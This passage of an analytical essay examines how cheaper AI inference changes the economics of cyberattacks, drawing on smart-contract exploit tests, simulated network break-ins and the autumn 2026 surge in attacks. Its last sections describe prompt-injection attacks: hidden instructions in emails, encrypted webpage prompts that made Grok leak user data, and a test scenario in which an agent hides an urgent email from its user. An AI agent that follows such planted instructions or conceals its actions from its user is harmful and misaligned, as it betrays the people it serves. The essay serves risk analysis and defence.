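Carlini and colleagues judged that this would not yet pay. Companies with millions of users offer an average reward of $501 for reporting a flaw of this type, and a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users is presumably worth far less. The inference cost of $90 per serious flaw also excludes the time spent checking reports. If each report took 15 minutes to check at $30 an hour, checking all 54 would cost $405, raising the full cost per serious flaw to $225. Making inference five times cheaper would reduce that only to $153. Carlini and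 colleagues expected later models to check their own findings, which would lower the cost much more than cheaper inference would.

Models make mistakes in this work, but attackers can tolerate them. If one attempted exploit in ten fails because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses about a tenth of the proceeds. The same error rate would be a much more serious problem for a benefits office making decisions about claims.

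Personalised email fraud (phishing) has different costs. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, estimated that a spammer could afford to spend at most about $0.00002 on personalising a message, or $20 per million emails. At GPT-6 Luna's late-2026 prices, reading 1,000 tokens about each recipient and writing 200 would cost $0.0002 per email, or $200 per million. That is ten times Herley's limit for spam of the sort sent in 2010. If prices keep falling five- to tenfold a year, the cost will reach that limit in 12 to 17 months.

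A fraudster who empties accounts can pay more per email than a spammer who sells pills. If the computation for a million emails costs $200, one extra victim who loses $200 covers it. Carlini and colleagues cite studies suggesting that models already write such messages as well as human experts, so the quality and price of the writing are unlikely to be the main obstacle. The fraudster still has to get a million emails past spam filters and find a money mule for each victim's money, and cheaper tokens do little to help with finding mules.

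Small organisations may be at greater risk than small accounts. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes a 50-person software company that faces little risk of an expert break-in, because the few people with the skill to do it have better targets. Irregular, which tests the hacking abilities of AI models, expects that protection to weaken as models take over the scarce expert work. Irregular sells security services and gives no costs for these attacks, so its argument depends on measurements made elsewhere.

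### A scan of 2,849 smart contracts

The best measurement of an attack's profit comes from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Their code is often public and they make payments without human approval, so a flaw can let a thief take money directly. Researchers can measure how much by running the theft on a private copy of the ledger.

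Xiao, Killian and colleagues did this on 3 October 2025 with agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They started with 9.4 million contracts that had appeared on one blockchain in the previous six months. They kept only those that issued a standard type of token, had traded in September, had public code and had at least $1,000 available to trade. That left 2,849 contracts, none of which had a known flaw.

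Each agent found two new flaws and wrote exploits that took $3,694 in the simulation. One run of GPT-5 over all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. On average, each flaw therefore cost $1,738 to find and yielded $1,847, a profit of $109. No one had to check the agents' reports by hand, because the simulation showed whether an exploit made money.

A real thief would have had other expenses. The table adds some invented but moderate ones: 20 hours of labour at $60 an hour, $200 for servers and accounts, a fifth of the proceeds for laundering, and a 1% chance of a punishment equivalent to losing $50,000.

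| | Actual price | Inference five times cheaper | Inference free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated proceeds | $3,694 | $3,694 | $3,694 |
| Inference | $3,476 | $695 | $0 |
| **Profit before other costs** | **$218** | **$2,999** | **$3,694** |
| Labour | $1,200 | $1,200 | $1,200 |
| Servers and accounts | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Laundering | $739 | $739 | $739 |
| Expected punishment | $500 | $500 | $500 |
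| **Profit after other costs** | **−$2,421** | **$360** | **$1,055** |

If inference is the only cost counted, a fivefold fall in its price multiplies the attack's profit by nearly 14. When the other costs are included, the same fall turns a clear loss into a small profit. After that, even free inference could add only another $695.

Cheaper scans also make contracts with less money worth attacking. At $1.22 a scan and one flaw per 1,425 contracts, a flawed contract had to yield $1,738 to cover the computation. At a fifth of that price, it has to yield $348. The researchers' last filter removed 20,651 contracts with less than $1,000 available, and some of these would now be worth scanning.

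The number of targets is limited, though. The 2,849 contracts were six months' worth, so a thief who repeated the scan would have about 475 new ones to check each month. At the same rate, the thief would find one exploitable flaw every three months, with average proceeds of $616 a month. Herley made the same objection to the idea of effortless automated crime, arguing that if a script finds dozens of victims one day, there is no particular reason to expect it to find dozens more the next.

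Attackers also compete for the same money. Four days after the agents found one of the two flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000. An anonymous volunteer rescued the funds that the other flaw had put at risk. If ten thieves each ran the scan at a fifth of the original price and were equally likely to get the money, each would spend $695 and take $369 on average.

The profit estimate is uncertain because it depends on only two finds. If scans of this size found two flaws on average, about one in seven would find none. The larger flaw brought in roughly $2,500, and without it the scan would have made a large loss. The timing also mattered, since the same exploit would have yielded nearly $19,000 in June.

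Xiao and colleagues expected attacks to become more profitable even if token prices stayed constant. Most of the cost came from contracts where the agent found nothing, and an attacker could avoid some of those with better filters. Agents were also getting more efficient. Over four generations of Claude models, the median number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%, so the same number of tokens produced about 3.4 times as many exploits as six months earlier.

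The same researchers tested ten models on 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025. The models produced working exploits for 207 of them and took $550 million in simulation. Some of those thefts could have been in the models' training data. On thefts that happened after the training data ended, the three best models took up to $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts. These totals don't measure profit, because the researchers chose contracts they already knew to be vulnerable, while a real attacker also has to pay to test the contracts that turn out to be sound.

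The 2026 rerun has the same limitation. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested models on contracts from 12 thefts reported after 1 January 2026. With eight tries at each, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 and took $35 million in simulation, $15 million more than the next best model. The rise from $4.6 million in the 2025 test overstates how much the models improved, because the rerun used different contracts and the proceeds depend mainly on how much money a contract holds. The rerun is good evidence that p has risen for contracts with a flaw to find, but it can't update the $109 profit because it gives no inference costs.

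### The owner's side of the sum

Owners can run the same scan before they release a contract, which is partly why the researchers published their test. An owner pays $1.22 to scan one contract, while an attacker who doesn't know where the flaws are pays $1,738 for each flaw found.

A scan could prevent an average of $1.30 in theft per contract, so at 2025 prices an owner who looked only at these figures would have gained eight cents. But unlike attackers, owners don't have to pay a launderer or risk arrest, and a contract that holds little on the day of its release may hold far more later. At a fifth of the 2025 price, a scan costs 24 cents, and owners have little reason to skip it.

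The owner has to be willing and able to act on the result, and small targets are often small because nobody maintains them. Xiao and colleagues got no answer from the developers of one flawed contract and found no way to contact the developer of the other. Only one developer of the flawed browser extensions replied to Carlini and colleagues and repaired the flaw.

Even a competent owner finds that tokens cost little compared with staff time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used several of them to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that one model found a five-step route to other users' data for under £150 in tokens, and that the whole two-week project used less than £1,000. Having a model read the source code took the most staff time, even though it looked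 like the easiest method. The model produced many alarming reports, and only the most experienced engineers could tell which were real.

### Break-ins on a simulated network

An attack on a smart contract targets a single program, whereas breaking into a company means moving from one machine to another past a long series of obstacles. AISI tests agents on this using "cyber ranges", simulated networks with deliberate weaknesses. The best known, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the test leaves out the cost of getting in.

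No model finished The Last Ones until the spring of 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished it in six of ten attempts and finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. By July, the best models were finishing The Last Ones six or seven times in ten. Kimi K3, a Chinese model then about to become available for download, finished once in ten attempts, according to AISI and its US counterpart's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

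Long attacks take a lot of tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. In separate hacking and software engineering tasks, the number of tokens needed rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's task, and billions for a week's work. As tokens get cheaper, attackers can therefore afford longer attacks for the same amount of money.

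Extra tokens raise the success rate, but with diminishing returns. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget on its separate hacking tasks added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the points lie on a logarithmic curve, then

success rate = 5% + 5.4 points × log₂(tokens ÷ 2 million)

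so going from 50 to 100 million tokens adds the same 5.4 points as going from 2 to 4 million.

This shape determines how long an attacker should let an agent keep trying. With a very small budget, almost every attempt fails, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, most of the money is spent continuing attempts that went wrong much earlier. AISI and Irregular both found that the cost per success first fell and then rose as the budget grew. The table applies the formula above with tokens at 20 cents per million and assumes that every attempt uses its full budget. The last two columns add $5 of labour and infrastructure to each attempt.

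| Tokens per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success, tokens only | With $5 of other costs | With $5 of other costs and tokens five times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5.0% | $8.00 | $108 | $102 |
| 3 million | 8.1% | $7.36 | $69 | $63 |
| 10 million | 17.5% | $11.43 | $40 | $31 |
| 20 million | 22.9% | $17.48 | $39 | $25 |
| 50 million | 30.0% | $33.33 | $50 | $23 |
| 100 million | 35.4% | $56.52 | $71 | $25 |

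If tokens are the only cost, the attacker does best by giving up after about 3 million of them and trying another target. If each attempt also has other costs, the attacker does better by persisting for longer. An 80% fall in token prices then raises the best budget per attempt from around 20 million tokens to around 50 million, and cuts the lowest cost per success by 41%, from $39 to $23. The larger budget also means that defenders face a more persistent agent.

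Defenders may gain less from larger budgets. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) found that success in investigating security alerts depends more on disciplined tool use than on how much the model reasons.

### What a run costs

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported the cost of runs on the range at the developers' advertised prices. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the Chinese model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

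DeepSeek's low price is less alarming because the model made less progress on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is older and weaker than Opus 4.5. GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of 32. If a model never finishes the range, it has no finite cost per success, however cheap each run is. AISI did not publish a price for the models that finish the range most often.

As a rough estimate, 20 hours of expert work costs $2,400 at the $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer. A model that finishes the work in six of ten runs is cheaper than the expert if each run costs less than $1,440, about 17 times the price of a run with Opus. The cost of inference is therefore unlikely to stop a criminal from trying to attack a network like this one.

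Attack work is also getting cheaper unevenly. DeepSeek V4-Pro came out five months after Opus 4.5 and performed about as well on shorter tasks. On the shorter tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a 45-fold difference. The difference between Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, released four months apart, was 2.5-fold. On the full range of tasks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 for a little over half the price. Short tasks may already cost pennies while the long chain of steps in a serious break-in remains much more expensive.

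### Nobody was defending

The ranges have no active defenders and no defensive software, and an agent that sets off an alarm faces no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but that the results cannot show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Even modest detection would raise the cost of a long attack. If defenders have a 2% chance of catching and expelling the intruder at each of 32 steps, the intruder gets through 52% of the time, and the cost per success roughly doubles. At 10% per step, the intruder gets through 3.4% of the time, and the cost per success rises 29-fold. The attacker may also lose the initial access, which could be worth more than the tokens. Real alarms don't work independently at each step, so these figures are only a guide to the size of the effect.

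AISI's test of its own platform provides a small sample of what real detection systems catch. A basic commercial system did not flag any of the agents' activity. A more advanced one detected some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to use other credentials. An intruder that makes thousands of attempts generates a lot of activity, which a defender who is monitoring for it can detect. But many of the small organisations that become worth attacking when attacks are cheap will have only a basic system or none.

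### People working with a model

AISI's agents worked alone. To find out how much models help people with limited skills, AISI commissioned a randomised trial from RAND, a research institute. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which gave 157 participants a set of hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Only half of the participants could use leading AI models.

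Access to AI made little measurable difference to whether people completed a whole attack. Almost no one completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Among those who finished an attack, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences in speed could be due to chance. The trial had so few people at each skill level that it could have missed a moderate effect.

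Taken at face value, the speeds imply that AI cut the labour needed to complete a challenge by 55% for novices and 29% for technical participants. AI mostly helped novices get started and did much less for the later steps, and attackers earn nothing until they finish an attack.

The trial used models that are now dated, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and ended about three months before AISI first saw a model complete The Last Ones. The models' safeguards also blocked requests from half of the participants with AI, and 40% of those participants had to ask at least three more times. A criminal with a newer model and no such safeguards would probably save more labour than these volunteers did, though no comparable trial has measured how much.

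## What has happened to attacks and losses

If cheaper inference makes more attacks profitable, attackers should make more attempts, and many of the new victims should be people and firms with little to take. Total losses may grow much more slowly, because they are the product of three quantities:

losses = attempts × success rate × average loss per success

Suppose attackers make five times as many attempts, each attempt is half as likely to succeed because they try every target they can reach, and they take half as much from each victim. There would then be 2.5 times as many successful break-ins, but total losses would rise by only a quarter.

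### The rise since September

For most of 2026, officials expected a surge in attacks but had not yet seen one. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software companies issued patches at record rates over the summer, but that there was no sign of a comparable rise in attacks by 22 September. On 3 November, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had still not observed exploitation rising in line with the discovery of flaws.

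Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the rise had started well before the November warning. Both statements can be true, since AI-assisted attacks could multiply from a low base without much effect on the total. But they suggest that officials can take two months or more to recognise such a change.

The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out a break-in. Security testers built these tools to probe their clients' systems. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC found that the tools work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but exploit no new kinds of weakness. They also generate a lot of traffic, which makes them easy to detect for now. The NCSC judged that good security practice would prevent nearly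 everything it had seen.

An attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina shows how little work an attacker can need to do. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, cites an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike for this account. CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that delegate decisions to agents.

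Governments have been among the victims. The British prime minister said attackers used AI against the Department for Work and Pensions in November, and Canada's government reported AI attacks on its own systems, according to *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026). The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public warning of 5 December, describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. (A US executive order prescribes the term "super intelligence" for AI.) Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026).

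None of these agencies published a count. "Marked" and "numerous" could describe a rise of 30% or 3,000%, so measuring the increase requires other records.

### Successful break-ins

Japan has the best official series. Companies in Japan must report a leak of personal information to the Personal Information Protection Commission within three to five days of discovering it. The commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June 2026, but 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 reports for September and 1,256 for the previous fiscal year.

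| Period | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | under 600 | under 6.6 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| 1–16 October 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of incidents rose fivefold between September and early October. Of the 830 October incidents, 588 affected fewer than 100,000 people. But large leaks also became more common, with four in October affecting more than 10 million people each, compared with two in the previous six months.

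There were probably fewer separate attacks than reports. If thieves break into one cloud provider that stores data for 50 companies, the commission may receive 50 reports. Nippon.com describes such incidents as increasingly common. However, the series leaves out financial and telecommunications firms, which lowers the count. The commission had never published preliminary figures before, so it is hard to tell how much these may change when revised.

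Companies that help victims recover from break-ins saw a smaller rise. Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) reports the results of a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms about October. Many of the firms put the increase in breaches between 30% and 100%. Incidents rose 72% from the previous October at Kroll, 60% at LevelBlue and 27% at Booz Allen Hamilton, while Sygnia reported three times as many attacks.

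Requests for help grew faster than that at some firms. Wiz had three times as many requests to investigate suspected breaches, and GuidePoint had five times as many calls from regular customers. But calls overcount break-ins when firms are too busy to take every case, because a victim whom one firm turns away will call another and be counted again. Counts of completed cases are too low at such times, since a firm with no free staff cannot take on more work.

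Sophos and Huntress both reported flat incident counts, although Sophos billed 23% more hours, so its average case took more work. Rapid7's count rose 41%, but its number of severe incidents stayed level. This is close to the break-even condition's prediction that cheaper attacks bring many more small intrusions and little change in large ones. However, Rapid7's figures cover only its own caseload, and the four very large leaks in Japan are evidence against this pattern.

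At some incident response firms, load clearly exceeded capacity. On 29 October, Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had in the first six months of the year. Attackers had the same problem. When an American company agreed to pay a ransom that month, the gang said it was too busy and asked the company to wait. Models had apparently sped up breaking in but not collecting payment. If that is common, the gangs' staffing will limit how fast ransom income can grow, much as the supply of money mules limits theft from bank accounts.

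### Money lost

Loss figures arrive much later than attack counts. Victims may need months to work out what a break-in cost them, insurers settle claims later still, and the FBI publishes each year's total the following spring, so full-year totals that include autumn 2026 will not appear until 2027.

In older figures, losses did not closely track the number of incidents. Fraud reports to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) were stable at about 2.6 million in 2023 and 2024, while reported losses rose 25% to $12.5 billion. Ransomware gangs listed more victims on their websites in 2024 than in any earlier year, but a larger share of victims refused to pay. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated in early 2025 that ransomware payments had fallen 35% in 2024, to about $814 million.

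| What the figure measures | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted attacks seen by the NCSC | since September 2026 | "marked rise", no count |
| Japanese breach reports per day | September to early October 2026 | up fivefold |
| Rapid7's incidents | October 2025 to October 2026 | up 41% |
| Rapid7's severe incidents | same months | level |
| Incidents at Sophos and at Huntress | same months | flat |
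| US fraud losses reported to the FTC | 2023 to 2024 | up 25% |
| Ransom payments, as estimated by Chainalysis | 2023 to 2024 | down 35% |

The last two rows predate the surge, so they can't show whether the surge has increased financial losses. They do give a reason not to infer losses from the rows above them.

A single theft can also distort an annual total. On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, more than a third of the $16.6 billion in losses from all internet crime that victims reported to the FBI in 2024. Reuters mentions the theft alongside a series of breaches that people in the industry attribute to AI, but does not say that these thieves used it. Next year's loss figures will look high whether or not AI made thousands of small crimes profitable. The median loss and the number of victims would be better tests of whether it did.

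### Cloned voices, invented people and automated conversation

Fraud against individuals and finance departments should be sensitive to the price of inference, because much of the work is conversation. Suppose a romance fraud takes 500 messages. If a model rereads 10,000 tokens of conversation before each message and generates a 50-token reply, the exchange costs about 51 cents at GPT-6 Luna's prices. A person who spends 40 hours on the same conversation at $3 an hour costs $120. If one target in 200 pays, using the model cuts the conversation cost per successful fraud from $24,000 to about $100.

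In the best-known case, thieves used AI to make one attack more convincing rather than to launch many attacks. In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup joined a video call with what appeared to be the firm's chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fakes made with AI. The employee then made 15 transfers, worth about $25 million in total. The crime became possible when the fakes became convincing. Cheaper inference was not what made it worthwhile, since the thieves could have paid a hundred times as much for computation and still made almost the same profit.

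Synthetic identities combine real and invented details into a person who doesn't exist. They may matter most in helping criminals get the money out. In November 2024, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned that criminals had opened bank accounts with identities probably made with generative AI, and had used the accounts to receive and launder the proceeds of other frauds. Such accounts can partly replace money mules. The difficulty of getting money out is one of the main limits on fraud, and it weakens if banks fail to catch these accounts.

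The FTC's figures suggest that fraud losses rose in 2024 because more people lost money. Among people who reported fraud, the share who had lost money rose from 27% in 2023 to 38% in 2024. The number of reports was stable, so about 41% more people lost money. Total losses rose only 25%, so the average loss per victim fell by about 11%.

Cheaper fraud should produce smaller average losses, while a higher share of people losing money fits better with more convincing fraud. The FTC's totals do not separate fraud that used AI, so they cannot show whether AI caused either change. People also report scams more readily when they have lost money, and rarely report a cloned-voice call they hung up on, so the share of reports with a loss is a poor measure of how often attempts succeed.

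### How much of the rise is visible

Defenders usually have to infer AI use from an attacker's behaviour. The FBI lists fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests and immediate use of newly found passwords as signs of an agent. Artex, the framework most often named in official warnings, can be easier to identify because its requests and file names may contain the word "artex". Careful attackers can remove the name, so counts of Artex attacks will miss many of them.

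The FBI first published guidance on identifying Artex on 13 November. Security teams that searched their logs afterwards could find AI-assisted attacks that they would have recorded as ordinary a month earlier. This inflates the apparent growth of AI-assisted attacks, but not counts such as Japan's, which include every kind of unauthorised access.

Noisy attacks can also inflate those counts, because victims notice more of them. Suppose 1,000 companies suffer a break-in in one month and 20% of them notice, which leads to 200 reports. The next month 2,000 companies suffer a break-in, and half of them notice because the intruders use noisy agents and the news has prompted companies to check their systems. The regulator receives 1,000 reports, five times as many as before, although break-ins have only doubled. This may explain some of Japan's increase, but probably not all of it, because most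 of the firms in the Reuters survey, which work in several countries, also reported more incidents.

### Price or capability

A gradual fall in prices does not explain the timing of the surge well. If inference gets ten times cheaper over a year, its price falls by about 17% a month. At an elasticity of 1.1, the highest of the earlier estimates, the number of tasks then grows by about 24% a month, but Japan's daily reports grew fivefold in roughly a month. A steady price fall could produce that only if the elasticity were about 8.5 or a very large number of targets happened to become profitable at the same moment.

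A sudden price cut is more plausible. At the same elasticity, OpenAI's cut to Luna's price on 30 July would multiply use by 5.9. But the cut came two months before the jump in Japan, and the NCSC describes attackers who use open-weight models or buy access from illegal resellers. A thief who resells stolen access can charge whatever buyers will pay, so AI companies' list prices are a poor guide to what these attackers pay.

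A free tool, Artex, appeared at about the right time. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that it came out in July as open-source software and that attackers were misusing it by August. It was no longer available on GitHub after 8 October, but by then it had spread too far for removal to matter much. A search of internet scans from June to late November found 8,427 Artex control panels open to the internet, 7,596 of which first appeared after the removal. Some belonged to researchers and security testers.

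Artex lowers the labour cost in the break-even condition and may raise the chance of success. It has models try a great many things, which is worthwhile only if tokens are cheap. In the following example, an attempt brings in $50 on average. An attempt made by hand with some help from a model takes ten hours at $30 an hour, whereas one made with Artex takes only $5 of someone's time. The example uses the inference costs of AISI's runs with Claude Opus and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and assumes the two models are equally good.

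| Cost of an attempt | Inference at $85 | Inference at $1.19 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours of skilled labour | $385 | $301 |
| Free tool and $5 of labour | $90 | $6 |

The attack is profitable only with both the tool and cheap inference. If the price falls first, attacks jump only when someone releases the tool. An observer would attribute the rise to the tool, although an attack with the tool at the old price would still lose $40. In a case like this, there is no correct way to divide the rise between the price and the tool.

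Better models also arrived in the same months. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, describes a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who mass-produced exploits. Otto concludes that AI has removed state hackers' skill advantage. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the NCSC announced a further step up in ability on 1 December, after two models solved AISI's hardest hacking test, which had no planted flaw.

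The newest models probably did not cause the autumn's attacks. CrowdStrike's analyst said that many of the groups it tracks manage with older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. Their attacks mostly use known weaknesses, which also suggests that they did not need the best model. The most likely explanation is cheap, moderately capable models and the software built around them. In that case, the attacks depended on low prices but were probably not triggered by them.

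Better data could separate the two effects, because they should leave different traces.

| Observation | If price is the main cause | If capability is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | Level or falling | Rising |
| New victims | Mostly smaller or less profitable | Include larger and better-defended ones |
| An old model gets cheaper | Misuse of it rises | Little change |
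| A better model appears at the same price | Little change | Misuse rises |

AI companies are in the best position to run the last two comparisons, since they can see both their prices and the accounts they ban for misuse. OpenRouter's summer promotion could have been such a test if OpenAI had added up misuse across all its models. If detected misuse of Luna rose from 10 cases to 60 while misuse of the other models fell from 90 to 45, the total would have risen by only 5%, and the discount would mostly have moved attackers to Luna from other models.

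Even this test would miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, where no company can see what they do. To study them, researchers would need victims' records, including records of failed attempts. Agents leave many traces, so many organisations already have those attempts in their logs. Researchers could compare the same organisations before and after a price cut or the release of a new tool to see whether attackers are trying more often or succeeding more often, which current breach counts can't show.

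## Each deployed AI system as a new point of entry

The attackers described so far mostly went after ordinary software and people. Cheap inference also gives them new targets, because organisations now use models to read text that anyone can send.

Suppose an electricity company uses a model to summarise customers' emails. A customer who has moved house asks for the final bill to be sent to a new address. The model reads the email, looks up the account, adds a two-sentence summary to the case file and changes the address. This saves a clerk five minutes without harming anyone.

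A fraudster could send the same request with an added line, in white letters on a white background, telling the tool to also change the bank account for refunds. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that this attack, called prompt injection, works because the operator's instructions and the fraudster's email reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow.

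How much damage the extra line can do depends on the tool's permissions.

| What the tool can do | Worst result of a hostile email |
|---|---|
| Summarise that email | A misleading summary |
| Look up other customers' accounts | Private data in the wrong case file |
| Send emails | Private data in the fraudster's inbox |
| Change records | Refunds paid to the fraudster |
| Pass its summary to a billing agent | The billing agent acts on an instruction that seems to come from inside the company |

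Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can leak data to an attacker. Removing any one of them blocks that kind of theft but not sabotage, because an agent can redirect a refund without sending data out of the company.

A model that summarises every file also reads every malicious instruction hidden in them. When staff summarised only the 2,000 hardest files, nobody would have read an instruction hidden in one of the other 98,000. Attackers don't need to know who uses such a tool. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and, if the attack works, compromise every agent that summarises it.

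### Attacks on products in use

In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Adversa got the chatbot Grok to leak users' chats and other personal information. The researcher put instructions on a webpage, encrypted so that safety filters could not read them. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Grok decrypted the instructions, followed them and sent the user's data to an outside address. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that Grok was still leaking data, although its developer had known of the flaw since June. In the same week, a similar attack made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

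These were demonstrations, and researchers have produced many of them. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four research teams that successfully attacked AI agents within ten days in July. One attack targeted Anthropic's browser extension, and another planted false information in an agent's memory. These results show that the products were vulnerable, but not how often thieves succeed.

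Criminals are at least trying to exploit AI agents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found live websites with hidden text meant to make visiting agents send cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing tools for such attacks. With an agent that pays in cryptocurrency, they would not need to recruit money mules.

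### Ten times safer, ten times as much use

Suppose each hostile text has a chance p of hijacking the agent that reads it, and each attempt is independent of the others. After n hostile texts,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^n

| Success rate per attempt | 100 hostile texts | 1,000 hostile texts | 10,000 hostile texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
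| 0.01% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

A company whose AI agent reads 1,000 hostile texts, each with a 0.1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of at least one break-in. If the company makes the agent ten times harder to fool but the agent then reads ten times as many hostile texts, the chance is still 63%.

Here n counts only hostile texts, which may be a tiny share of everything the agent reads. If one in 100 of the office's 100,000 files contains an injection, n is 1,000 a year. It can grow because the office processes more files or because more people plant instructions in them. If prices fall tenfold a year and elasticity is 0.5, as assumed earlier, the number of tasks grows 3.2-fold a year. Even if the hostile share never rose, the injections' success rate would then have to fall by more than two-thirds every year to keep the risk constant.

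### Success rates in tests

The security company Gray Swan worked with AI companies and government institutes to run a three-week public competition in hijacking AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that used business tools such as email and payment systems, compared with 3.1% against agents operating a computer through its screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

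In one scenario, similar to the case of the electricity company's tool, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A fake marketing email contains instructions for the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The user gets a normal-looking summary and misses the deadline.

In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in about half of those cases. The 16% figure is more relevant for an agent that handles alerts overnight with nobody reading its replies. However, the contestants could see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack, which real attackers rarely can. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks that get only one exchange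 with the agent.

Newer models generally resist attacks better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, gives results from a later Gray Swan benchmark. The chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts was 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. By September, Gray Swan had added 670 attacks and nine scenarios. On this version, the chance was 4.8% for Opus 5 and 1.0% for the newer Fable 5.1.

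The trend has exceptions. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5, with attack success rates within 15 attempts of 20.0% and 20.8% respectively.

Cheaper models can be much easier to fool. On the July benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts was 30.4% for the mid-range GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for Luna, the model whose price OpenAI cut by 80% that month. An office that chooses Luna over Sol so that it can afford to process every file would more than double this risk. However, in Anthropic's browser tests, the mid-range Claude Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better than the larger Opus 5.

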